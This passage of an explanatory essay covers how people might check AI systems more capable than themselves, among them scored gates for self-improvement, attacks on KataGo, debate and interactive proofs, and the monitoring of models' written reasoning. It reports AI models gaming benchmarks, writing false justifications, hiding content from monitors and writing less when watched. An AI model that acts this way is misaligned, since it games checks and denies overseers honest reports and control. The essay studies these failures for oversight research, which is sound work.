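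The formula gives the worst case, and the error is often much smaller. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use the same argument but tighten the bound for searches in which most replies are rejections. If 7 of 50 candidates are improvements, the AI learns only where those 7 fall in the sequence. There are about 14 million possible patterns, compared with 10¹⁵ for 50 arbitrary replies. With 5,000 cases, their bound on the error is 4.7 percentage points, and the errors they observed on five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

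They also found that, on eight datasets, Claude agents that received one-bit replies did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Serious overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the agents' models then did over 10% better on those examples than on fresh ones. But *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models searching for programs will tailor them to a benchmark even when they aren't prompted to game it.

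A gate must also distinguish small real improvements from lucky scores. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model spend 200 rounds improving a program that predicts types of forest, with up to eight proposals per round. They used the same 2,000 test cases in every round and checked accepted changes on 50,000 fresh ones. Under one common selection rule, 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. Sun and colleagues' gate reveals only whether it accepts each change, and it requires enough evidence to account for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. It accepted about 96 changes over 30 runs, and all were real improvements.

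The drawback is that the gate becomes less sensitive over time. Suppose the old and new programs disagree on 10% of cases and the owners will tolerate a 5% chance of any false acceptance. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 6.3 by round 200, after three acceptances.

Even so, the strict gate's final programs improved by 7.02 points on average, almost the same as the 7.04 points from always taking the top scorer. About a fifth of the changes the simpler rule accepted were false improvements, but they evidently did little lasting harm. Such errors would matter more if one bad change could disable a safeguard.

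### What win rate missed in Go

All these calculations concern average performance, but an AI with an excellent average can still fail badly in rare situations. An older example is KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when researchers attacked it in 2022. KataGo learned by playing against itself. In its original training, a new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Self-play eventually made KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

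In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network solely to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The network won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour, the network still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays poorly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often falls only one move before the capture. A human expert learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

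The win-rate test was unlikely to reveal this weakness because both players in every test game came from the same training process. A new network did not lose games by misjudging rings if its opponent had not learned to attack them. Guo and colleagues' models had much the same problem when they wrote the same mistaken assumption into both a program and its tests.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. A later network, playing with almost no search, lost only 119 of 2,050 games to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training, and it won 47% of its games against the same network playing at a superhuman setting.

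Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was more of the developers' special training, and the second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The table shows how new attackers performed against these two.

| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
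| Special training, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Special training, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The other attacks were variations on the ring attack, which people can easily teach a beginner to handle. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too.

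The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computing. But the defender from the nine rounds had learned to beat every attacker it trained against, and that record was a poor guide to how it would do against a new one. A new attacker won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender had.

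## Can a weak verifier check a stronger AI's work?

People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The gap in difficulty between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. People can therefore accept factors that pass this check from any AI, however capable or dishonest.

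A weak verifier can sometimes check a stronger AI's work, which is the main reason to hope that people can supervise AIs more capable than themselves. It can do so directly when a short piece of evidence settles the question. For example, a completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution. But an AI might claim that a giant Sudoku has exactly 10³⁰ solutions. No computer could read the full list, and the list alone would not show that it was complete.

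### Checking a count without counting

A weak verifier can check claims like this with an interactive proof, in which it asks the AI (the *prover*) random questions. A true claim passes, and a false one fails except with a small probability that the verifier can choose. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues devised around 1990, works this way.

Suppose a lamp has two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and lights if at least one is 1. The prover claims that three of the four settings light the lamp. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it isn't, so the prover is claiming that its values for the four settings add up to 3.

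1. The prover adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's expression then equals 8, so the formula with x = 7 should add up to 8 over the two values of y.
3. The prover sends the formula with x = 7, which is 7 − 6y. Its values for y = 0 and y = 1 are 7 and 1, which add up to 8.
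4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and the prover's expression equals −11. The verifier then works out x + y − xy for x = 7 and y = 3, also gets −11, and accepts.

A switch can't be set to 7, but the formula still has a value there, and the verifier can use such values to catch lies. Suppose the prover claims that all four settings light the lamp. The correct expression, x + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1. The verifier accepts only expressions whose graphs are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. These two cross at x = 0, so the prover escapes detection if the verifier picks 0. If the verifier picks 7, the prover's expression gives a total of 15, but the true total is 8. The prover then has to lie again about y, and the verifier will probably catch the lie in the last calculation. If the verifier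 picks each number at random from 0 to 100, a false claim passes at most about 2% of the time.

With two switches it would be quicker to try all four settings. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds and one final calculation. (More complicated formulas give curves instead of lines, and two curves can cross a few more times.)

A 2% error rate is too high for an AI that can keep trying, because the verifier would accept a false claim at least once in 50 attempts about 63% of the time. Picking the random numbers from a range of 10¹⁸ makes the risk negligible. Unlike a fixed test suite, this check stays reliable with repeated use because the verifier picks new numbers each time.

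Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time. But as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate*, such results assume an exactly defined calculation. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgment, for which nobody has a formula. The verifier in the example finished by calculating the formula's value with a switch set to 7, and a lawyer judging a contract has no equivalent step.

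### Two AIs and a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes replacing the random questions with an opponent. One AI gives an answer, another argues that it is wrong, and a person decides which AI won.

Suppose the answer comes from a calculation with a million steps. The first AI states the final result and the result halfway through. If the final result is wrong, one of the halves contains a mistake, and the second AI says which. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. Some steps can require human judgment, because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions. If both AIs play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE.

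*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation. The second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

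### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Perfect play requires the honest AI to find the mistake, which it may be unable to do even when it knows there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A dishonest AI claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest AI divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor.

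The honest AI knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which. If it guesses, the dishonest AI divides the chosen part into ten again. After six rounds, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the part the honest AI has chosen still contains the factor. The false claim almost always wins, although both AIs know that it is false. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose naturally in experiments.

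*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest AI then needs little more computing power than it took to solve the task. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person could give feedback on an entire contract after reading a few sentences. This assumes that the AI can produce a complete argument, which for a large program would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection.

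Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, which keeps the arguments short. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns more for exposing larger errors.

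In the prime number example, the estimator can label the number as not prime and still give each of the ten parts a 90% chance of containing no factor. A prover that can't locate the factor can't pick out a part for which 90% is badly wrong, so it earns little. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with about as much computing power as a dishonest prover can match it on average. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division, so that number has to be small.

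This protocol assumes that the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose an argument concludes that most of 12 studies find that a drug works, because 8 of them do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If two chosen at random are wrong, each of the eight changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps that must all hold fails if any one step is wrong, so its ρ is 12.

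The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates for the studies and 1,728 for the proof. The estimator can also defeat a correct but unstable argument by giving many subclaims low probabilities, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting good work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and debating the rest. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability.

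Chen, Kalai and Xi use only one AI because, they argue, debate needs two AIs of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They cite a proof that no method with a single AI can work for every calculation that relies on human judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore assume either that the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong, or that the judgments follow a simple mathematical formula.

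Suppose an AI's conclusion rests on 10,000 predictions of what a person would say, and would still hold if up to 1% of them were wrong. The AI first commits to all 10,000 predictions. If more than 1% are wrong, asking a person about 299 of them at random will reveal an error with 95% probability, by the same arithmetic as for the sorting tests. The AI also has to show that it combined the predictions correctly, which it can do with an interactive proof. The number of questions depends on the tolerated error rate, so 299 would also be enough for a million predictions. The full protocol is more complicated, especially when some questions depend on earlier answers.

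Robustness is a reasonable requirement, because a conclusion that one mistaken human judgment can overturn is not very reliable. But all these protocols use human judgment as the standard of truth, so if most people would make the same mistake about a contract, even a perfect protocol will confirm that mistake.

### Debates with real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate facts about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were not experts, and the researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a false belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

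The debate percentages fit 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it. That is a real improvement, but guessing between two answers would give 50%, and the sample is too small to rule out that the judges ended up no better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance.

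*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second AI criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged it. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a judge, owners could test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and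 whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Judging is harder when the debaters are being trained, because they learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate makes models less likely to game their scores than ordinary training on AI feedback does. They also say nobody has yet worked out how to stop debaters from exploiting the judge.

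### The cost of being easy to check

A correct answer is of limited use to a verifier who can't follow its reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

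To restore legibility, the researchers trained the model against a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. In each round, the verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The large model then earned rewards for solutions the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from the wrong solutions that the last one had accepted.

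Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, until the solutions were as legible as the original model's. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone, solving about 60% of the problems instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

The method depended on the size of the verifier. One with a ten-thousandth of the model's computing power was too weak, and one as large as the model did not become harder to fool. The sneaky role may also have mattered, because when the researchers rewarded the model simply for convincing the verifier, they found no clear evidence that people could judge its solutions better. The training also used problems with known answers, and people will not have those answers for work they can't do themselves.

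Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small, older models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The solver alone got 57.0% of test problems right. Adding a "translator" that learned to keep the solver's answer while making the argument easier to check barely changed accuracy (56.9%), whereas a model trained in the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they note that the original method might have done better if the model had been allowed to reason before writing its solution. A translation can also support an answer without showing how the solver reached it.

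### Is alignment research easier to judge than to do?

The most important work people might hand to an AI is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just capable enough to do this research and letting it help with the rest of the alignment problem. His plan requires people to recognise when the AI's research is good.

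In the discussion of *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Wentworth argued that checking is no easier than producing when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty, because only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good. In another commenter's illustration, if 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would impress a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a randomly chosen impressive document is correct about once in 10³⁰ times. Longer review would reduce the number of impressive documents, but perhaps not by enough.

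Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to human research, since most possible documents that impress a human reviewer are bad, whoever writes them. This is a good objection to the numbers, because neither people nor AIs choose documents at random. Wentworth answered that researchers can examine their own thinking as well as the result, while an AI may find it easier to invent a plausible line of thought than to follow one.

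Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about which fields are easy to judge. Christiano pointed to mathematics, physics and computer science, where people recognise good ideas much more easily than they find them, and put alignment somewhere in the middle. He conceded that fooling people is easier than doing good work if they look only briefly, but he thinks good work soon becomes easier with long reviews and well-informed critics. Wentworth replied that judging is easy in those fields because they have precise concepts, which alignment still lacks. Christiano thinks people could recognise such concepts more easily than invent them.

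Cryptography supports both sides. People can confirm an attack on a cipher far more easily than they can find one. But another commenter guessed that designing AES, a standard encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher secure. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

Leike doubted that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, but was optimistic that people with AI assistants could judge research better than they could produce it. An assistant might point out a flaw the reviewer would have missed. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues support this hope only when the assistant can recognise bad work and the reviewer checks its objections.

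Yudkowsky makes a more general version of the objection. He argues that people can train an AI to solve a problem if they can verify solutions to it, but that otherwise training produces an AI that finds the flaws in their judgment. He imagines a foundation that holds essay contests to learn what it has got wrong about AI, but whose judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on those judgments would learn to reassure the foundation, even if it knew the foundation was wrong.

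Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, replied that people need not judge the final conclusions. They could train an AI to change its mind in response to evidence as a careful researcher would, check that it isn't pretending, and let it work for much longer than a person could. It would then supervise a slightly more capable successor, and so on. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer said that the chain depends on trust rather than control. People would still have to judge whether the first AI is pretending, and he accepted that this is most of the problem.

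The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and argues that people normally do both. They trust a colleague's paper partly because they have reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI. Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can judge it, which helps show where each side is right.

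| Kind of claim | How people can check it | Is checking easier than producing? |
|---|---|---|
| "This program meets its specification" | A proof | Yes, even if the AI is trying to deceive them |
| "This training method makes models lie less often" | New experiments | Usually, if the AI can't predict or influence the tests |
| "This AI would stay safe with far more power" | Mostly argument | Often not, especially if the AI was selected for convincing people |

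Christiano's argument fits the first two rows well. Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's arguments fit the third row best, but they also apply to the second when an AI can make a model look honest in every experiment people think to run. The specification in the first row may depend on a claim like those in the third, such as the claim that a program with the specified property can't be used to cause harm.

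Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging research by argument alone, as in philosophy or forecasting. He hopes that AIs can first automate the experimental part of alignment research. People could then use the results to improve the tools they use to judge the rest, such as debate and methods for looking inside models. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this stage won't require major theoretical advances that experiments can't test. The hard part will be knowing how far to trust the new tools. Researchers can measure how well debate works on questions with known answers, but they don't have a known answer to whether an AI will stay safe once it is much more powerful.

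## Would an AI stay within what can be checked, and what would it lose?

An AI that makes only checkable changes gives up every improvement its verifier could never accept. The limit is the *verification frontier*, the set of tasks for which a given verifier could accept some solution. Better search for solutions doesn't enlarge this set. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, calls it the "closure frontier" and gives an example small enough to count.

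### Eight inputs and seven operators

A program takes eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Four operators combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine the four results in pairs, and a final operator combines the last two results into the output. Each operator is AND (1 if both its inputs are 1), OR (1 if at least one is) or XOR (1 if exactly one is). At first, all seven are AND.

An agent has to change the program's operators so that the program behaves like a target program the agent cannot see. The verifier runs each proposal on all 256 possible inputs and accepts it only if every output is right. Under the old permissions, the agent may change only the first four operators, which allows 3⁴ = 81 programs. These all behave differently, so the frontier contains 81 targets. The new permissions cover all seven operators and allow 3⁷ = 2,187 programs.

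Lu compared a blind search, which submits one program after another, with a guided search, which also uses feedback from each rejection. In the guided search, the verifier returns an input on which the program failed and the correct output for it. The agent then skips every program that would get that input wrong.

| Operators the agent may change | Targets within the frontier | Average checks, blind search | Average checks, guided search |
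|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

With all seven operators available, feedback cuts the number of checks by a factor of about 100 without adding a single target. (The saving in computing time is smaller, because the agent still has to go through the programs it skips.)

Under the old permissions, no search can find a program that matches some targets. One such target outputs 1 when either the first four inputs or the last four are all 1, so it outputs 1 on 11110000. AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into 0, so on this input the second half of the agent's program produces 0 whichever operators it uses. The final operator is still AND, so the whole program outputs 0. The agent can match this target only if it is permitted to change the final operator.

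Lu proves a general version of this. If a new version of an AI gets a solution accepted for a task outside the old frontier, then either the old rules did not allow the verifier to see the evidence for that solution, or the old verifier would not have accepted it. Lu calls the result elementary, but it is easy to overlook when a benchmark score goes up. The score may have risen without extending the frontier, because the AI is searching better or routinely using permissions that used to be optional.

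An AI can do a great deal within a fixed frontier. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Claude was much better at searching than earlier systems, but Lean checked the proof by rules it had already used for years. In mathematics, then, an AI loses very little by staying within the frontier. In Lu's example, by contrast, the old permissions exclude 96% of the targets that the new ones allow, although a count of targets doesn't measure how valuable the missing ones are.

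If the verifier is external, only the owners can extend the frontier. Extending it is safe in Lu's example because the verifier tests every input. If it tested only ten inputs, the new permissions would also give the agent many more ways to pass with a wrong program.

### The air conditioner problem

The owners may not know what they are missing. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an AI uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a beginner, but the beginner still knows that it won't knock the board over.

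In the strong form of uncontainability, the AI knows facts that people don't, and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 10th century who wants to cool a house, and who might think of diverting a stream through the living room. If this person were shown a blueprint for an air conditioner, they would not see that it would work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. If AIs come to understand the world much better than people do, people may be just as unable to recognise the AIs' best plans as good.

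The case for expecting this is strongest in fields that people understand poorly, such as human psychology, where past discoveries have often been surprising. It is weaker where the rules are well known. *Strong uncontainability* suggests that no AI, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. The article also points out that every earlier generation understood the laws of nature incompletely, which is a reason to doubt that our own understanding is complete.

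Tests can still bring some unfamiliar inventions inside the frontier, provided that trying them is safe. The 10th-century householder could not judge the blueprint, but could switch on a finished machine and feel the room get cooler. However, tests cover only the effects people think to measure. Many 20th-century cooling systems used gases that damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to discover this.

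The AI could also supply the missing facts, which would be a successful export. It could begin with the relation between pressure and temperature, which anyone can test with a pump, and work up to the whole machine. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people would be unable to understand some strategies even after an explanation, as a chimpanzee is unable to understand an air conditioner.

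### Blocking one route at a time

Instead of approving each strategy in advance, people could forbid the bad ones. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this tends to fail. If X is the best option a search finds and people penalize it, the next-best option is often a close substitute that the penalty doesn't cover.

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and helps with the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine instead. They penalise every known drug, and it starts planning research on a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer the drugs, and then advertising them so that people want them. After each correction the AI behaves well for a time, so the problem looks solved until the AI becomes more capable and finds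 new options.

Arbital lists three conditions for this pattern. The AI must search for whatever best meets some criterion, the domain must be too complicated for people to list all the close substitutes, and people must lack an exact definition of what they want. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses because anyone can check every square, and the third fails in chess because the rules define a win exactly.

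One commenter objected that sensible designers would never build an AI that maximises a crude goal subject to a list of exceptions, because the approach is obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky suspected that the commenter's preferred designs would also end up maximising something over a large set of options. The commenter is probably right about what designers intend, but owners who select an AI's changes by score and add a new test after each failure have unintentionally built something much like the AI the commenter dismissed.

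Another response is to have the AI learn the general rule behind the corrections. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether enough examples would make this possible. The AI might infer a different rule from the one people had in mind, or learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples. A comment on it describes a real case from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own heuristics. Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and several times, when a rule change blocked one strategy, it found a similar one.

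Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. Lu's permissions work this way, letting the agent change only certain operators. The drawback is that such a list also excludes every good strategy, such as the air conditioner, that the people who wrote it didn't think of.

### An AI that does not improve itself

A more cautious plan avoids self-improvement altogether. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI built only from algorithms that people understand. It would get its power from a very large number of computers, and people would continuously monitor its work. Because it would not modify itself, they would not have to check a succession of new designs.

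An AI that refrained from improving itself would forgo whatever it could have gained, and nobody knows how much that is. If the gains are large, a less careful competitor will overtake it. Good intentions may also not be enough to stop it from improving itself. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic, but they invented calculators, and an AI that "wants" to think differently from how it was designed to might likewise build a tool that does the thinking for it.

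A commenter doubted that the plan describes a distinct kind of AI. The commenter argued that developers already use powerful software to design AI systems, that the software keeps improving, and that at some point people will have nothing left to add. They saw no clear line between that process and self-modification. The reply was that what matters is whether people still understand the algorithm. Training changes a neural network's weights, but the training method stays the same and people know how it works.

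That reply defends a weaker standard than the name "known algorithm" suggests. The plan would remove the need to check constant changes, but people would still have to check an original network they cannot read. Leading companies have done the opposite, as shown by Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads.

The same discussion raises the possibility that AI will speed up work on capability, which experiments can check, more than work on control, which may need a person's judgment.

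### Reasoning that people can read

Since about 2024, leading models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, usually in ordinary language. A language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces, so writing down intermediate results and reading them back helps it with long problems, as it helps people with long division. Outsiders can also read this text, so it offers a practical test of whether AIs remain checkable as they become more capable.

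Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw a rare opportunity in monitoring an AI's reasoning, which may reveal an intention to misbehave before it is visible in the AI's actions. They warned that the method misses some misbehavior and may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The paper's many contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

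Several training pressures can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning has to be useful to the model but not to a reader. The same pressure made the maths solutions in the prover-verifier experiments hard to follow. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it is doing, and the score is the same either way. Rewarding brevity saves money, but the model then leaves out steps that a monitor could have used.

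New designs could remove the text that monitors read. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts for AISI and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. For example, future models might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become dominant. Written reasoning was the most informative signal available to monitors, and methods for looking inside the network were not yet mature enough to replace it.

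#### What the tests found

Written reasoning was an incomplete record from the start. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

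An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is not always misleading. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures.

A model's written reasoning is harder to fake if the model can't shape it on request. In March 2026 the evidence on this looked reassuring. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that OpenAI and several universities tested 13 models, and even the best followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only about 15% of the time. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed only 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI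 can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also sometimes wrote less when researchers told it that a monitor was reading.

OpenAI said this does not mean that Astra routinely deceives people. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be better behaved, but a low number of warnings is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model is harder to monitor.

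AISI reported similar trends in December 2026. It measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly telling models to do it, and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

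Giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so this result may not be typical. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed. One possible explanation for the worse result is that a plausible justification persuades the monitor, especially when the monitor is from the same model family and has similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective.

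Lu's frontier depends on what an AI *could* show a verifier, whereas these results concern what it does show. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything could still write out the solution, but it no longer has to. People who want to read its reasoning therefore have to require the model to write it out, and then find a way to check that the text matches the calculation.

### What competition rewards

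Even if an AI would stay within what can be checked, its developer has commercial reasons to go further. Suppose two companies start with equally good AIs. One accepts only changes it can verify and makes its AI 20% better each month, while the other accepts anything that seems to work and improves by 30%. After a year, the second company's AI is 2.6 times as good on the same measure. If improvements compound, even a modest slowdown from verification can therefore become decisive.

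There are signs of this pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers were getting far less time with new models as companies raced to release them. OpenAI measured and disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability but still released the model. The commenter who doubted the known-algorithm plan thought any plan to use less efficient AI would fail unless the world became convinced the danger was extreme.

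But competition also rewards work that people can check. Training works best when a program can score the results, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and coding. Customers can hand over far more work if they don't have to review it all themselves. Google's engineers chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula over a neural network partly because they could read it. A company that gets better at writing specifications can check more of its AI's work, and may gain more from that than from accepting unchecked changes.

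Nobody has measured how much capability an AI would lose by staying within what can be checked. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must miss infinitely many improvements, but that does not show that any of them matter commercially. The pressure to go beyond what can be checked is probably strongest for skills such as choosing research directions, where nobody can write the specification and the potential gains are large. Rules that apply to every company would weaken that pressure, but only if someone can tell whether companies are following them.

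### Would the AI itself hold back?

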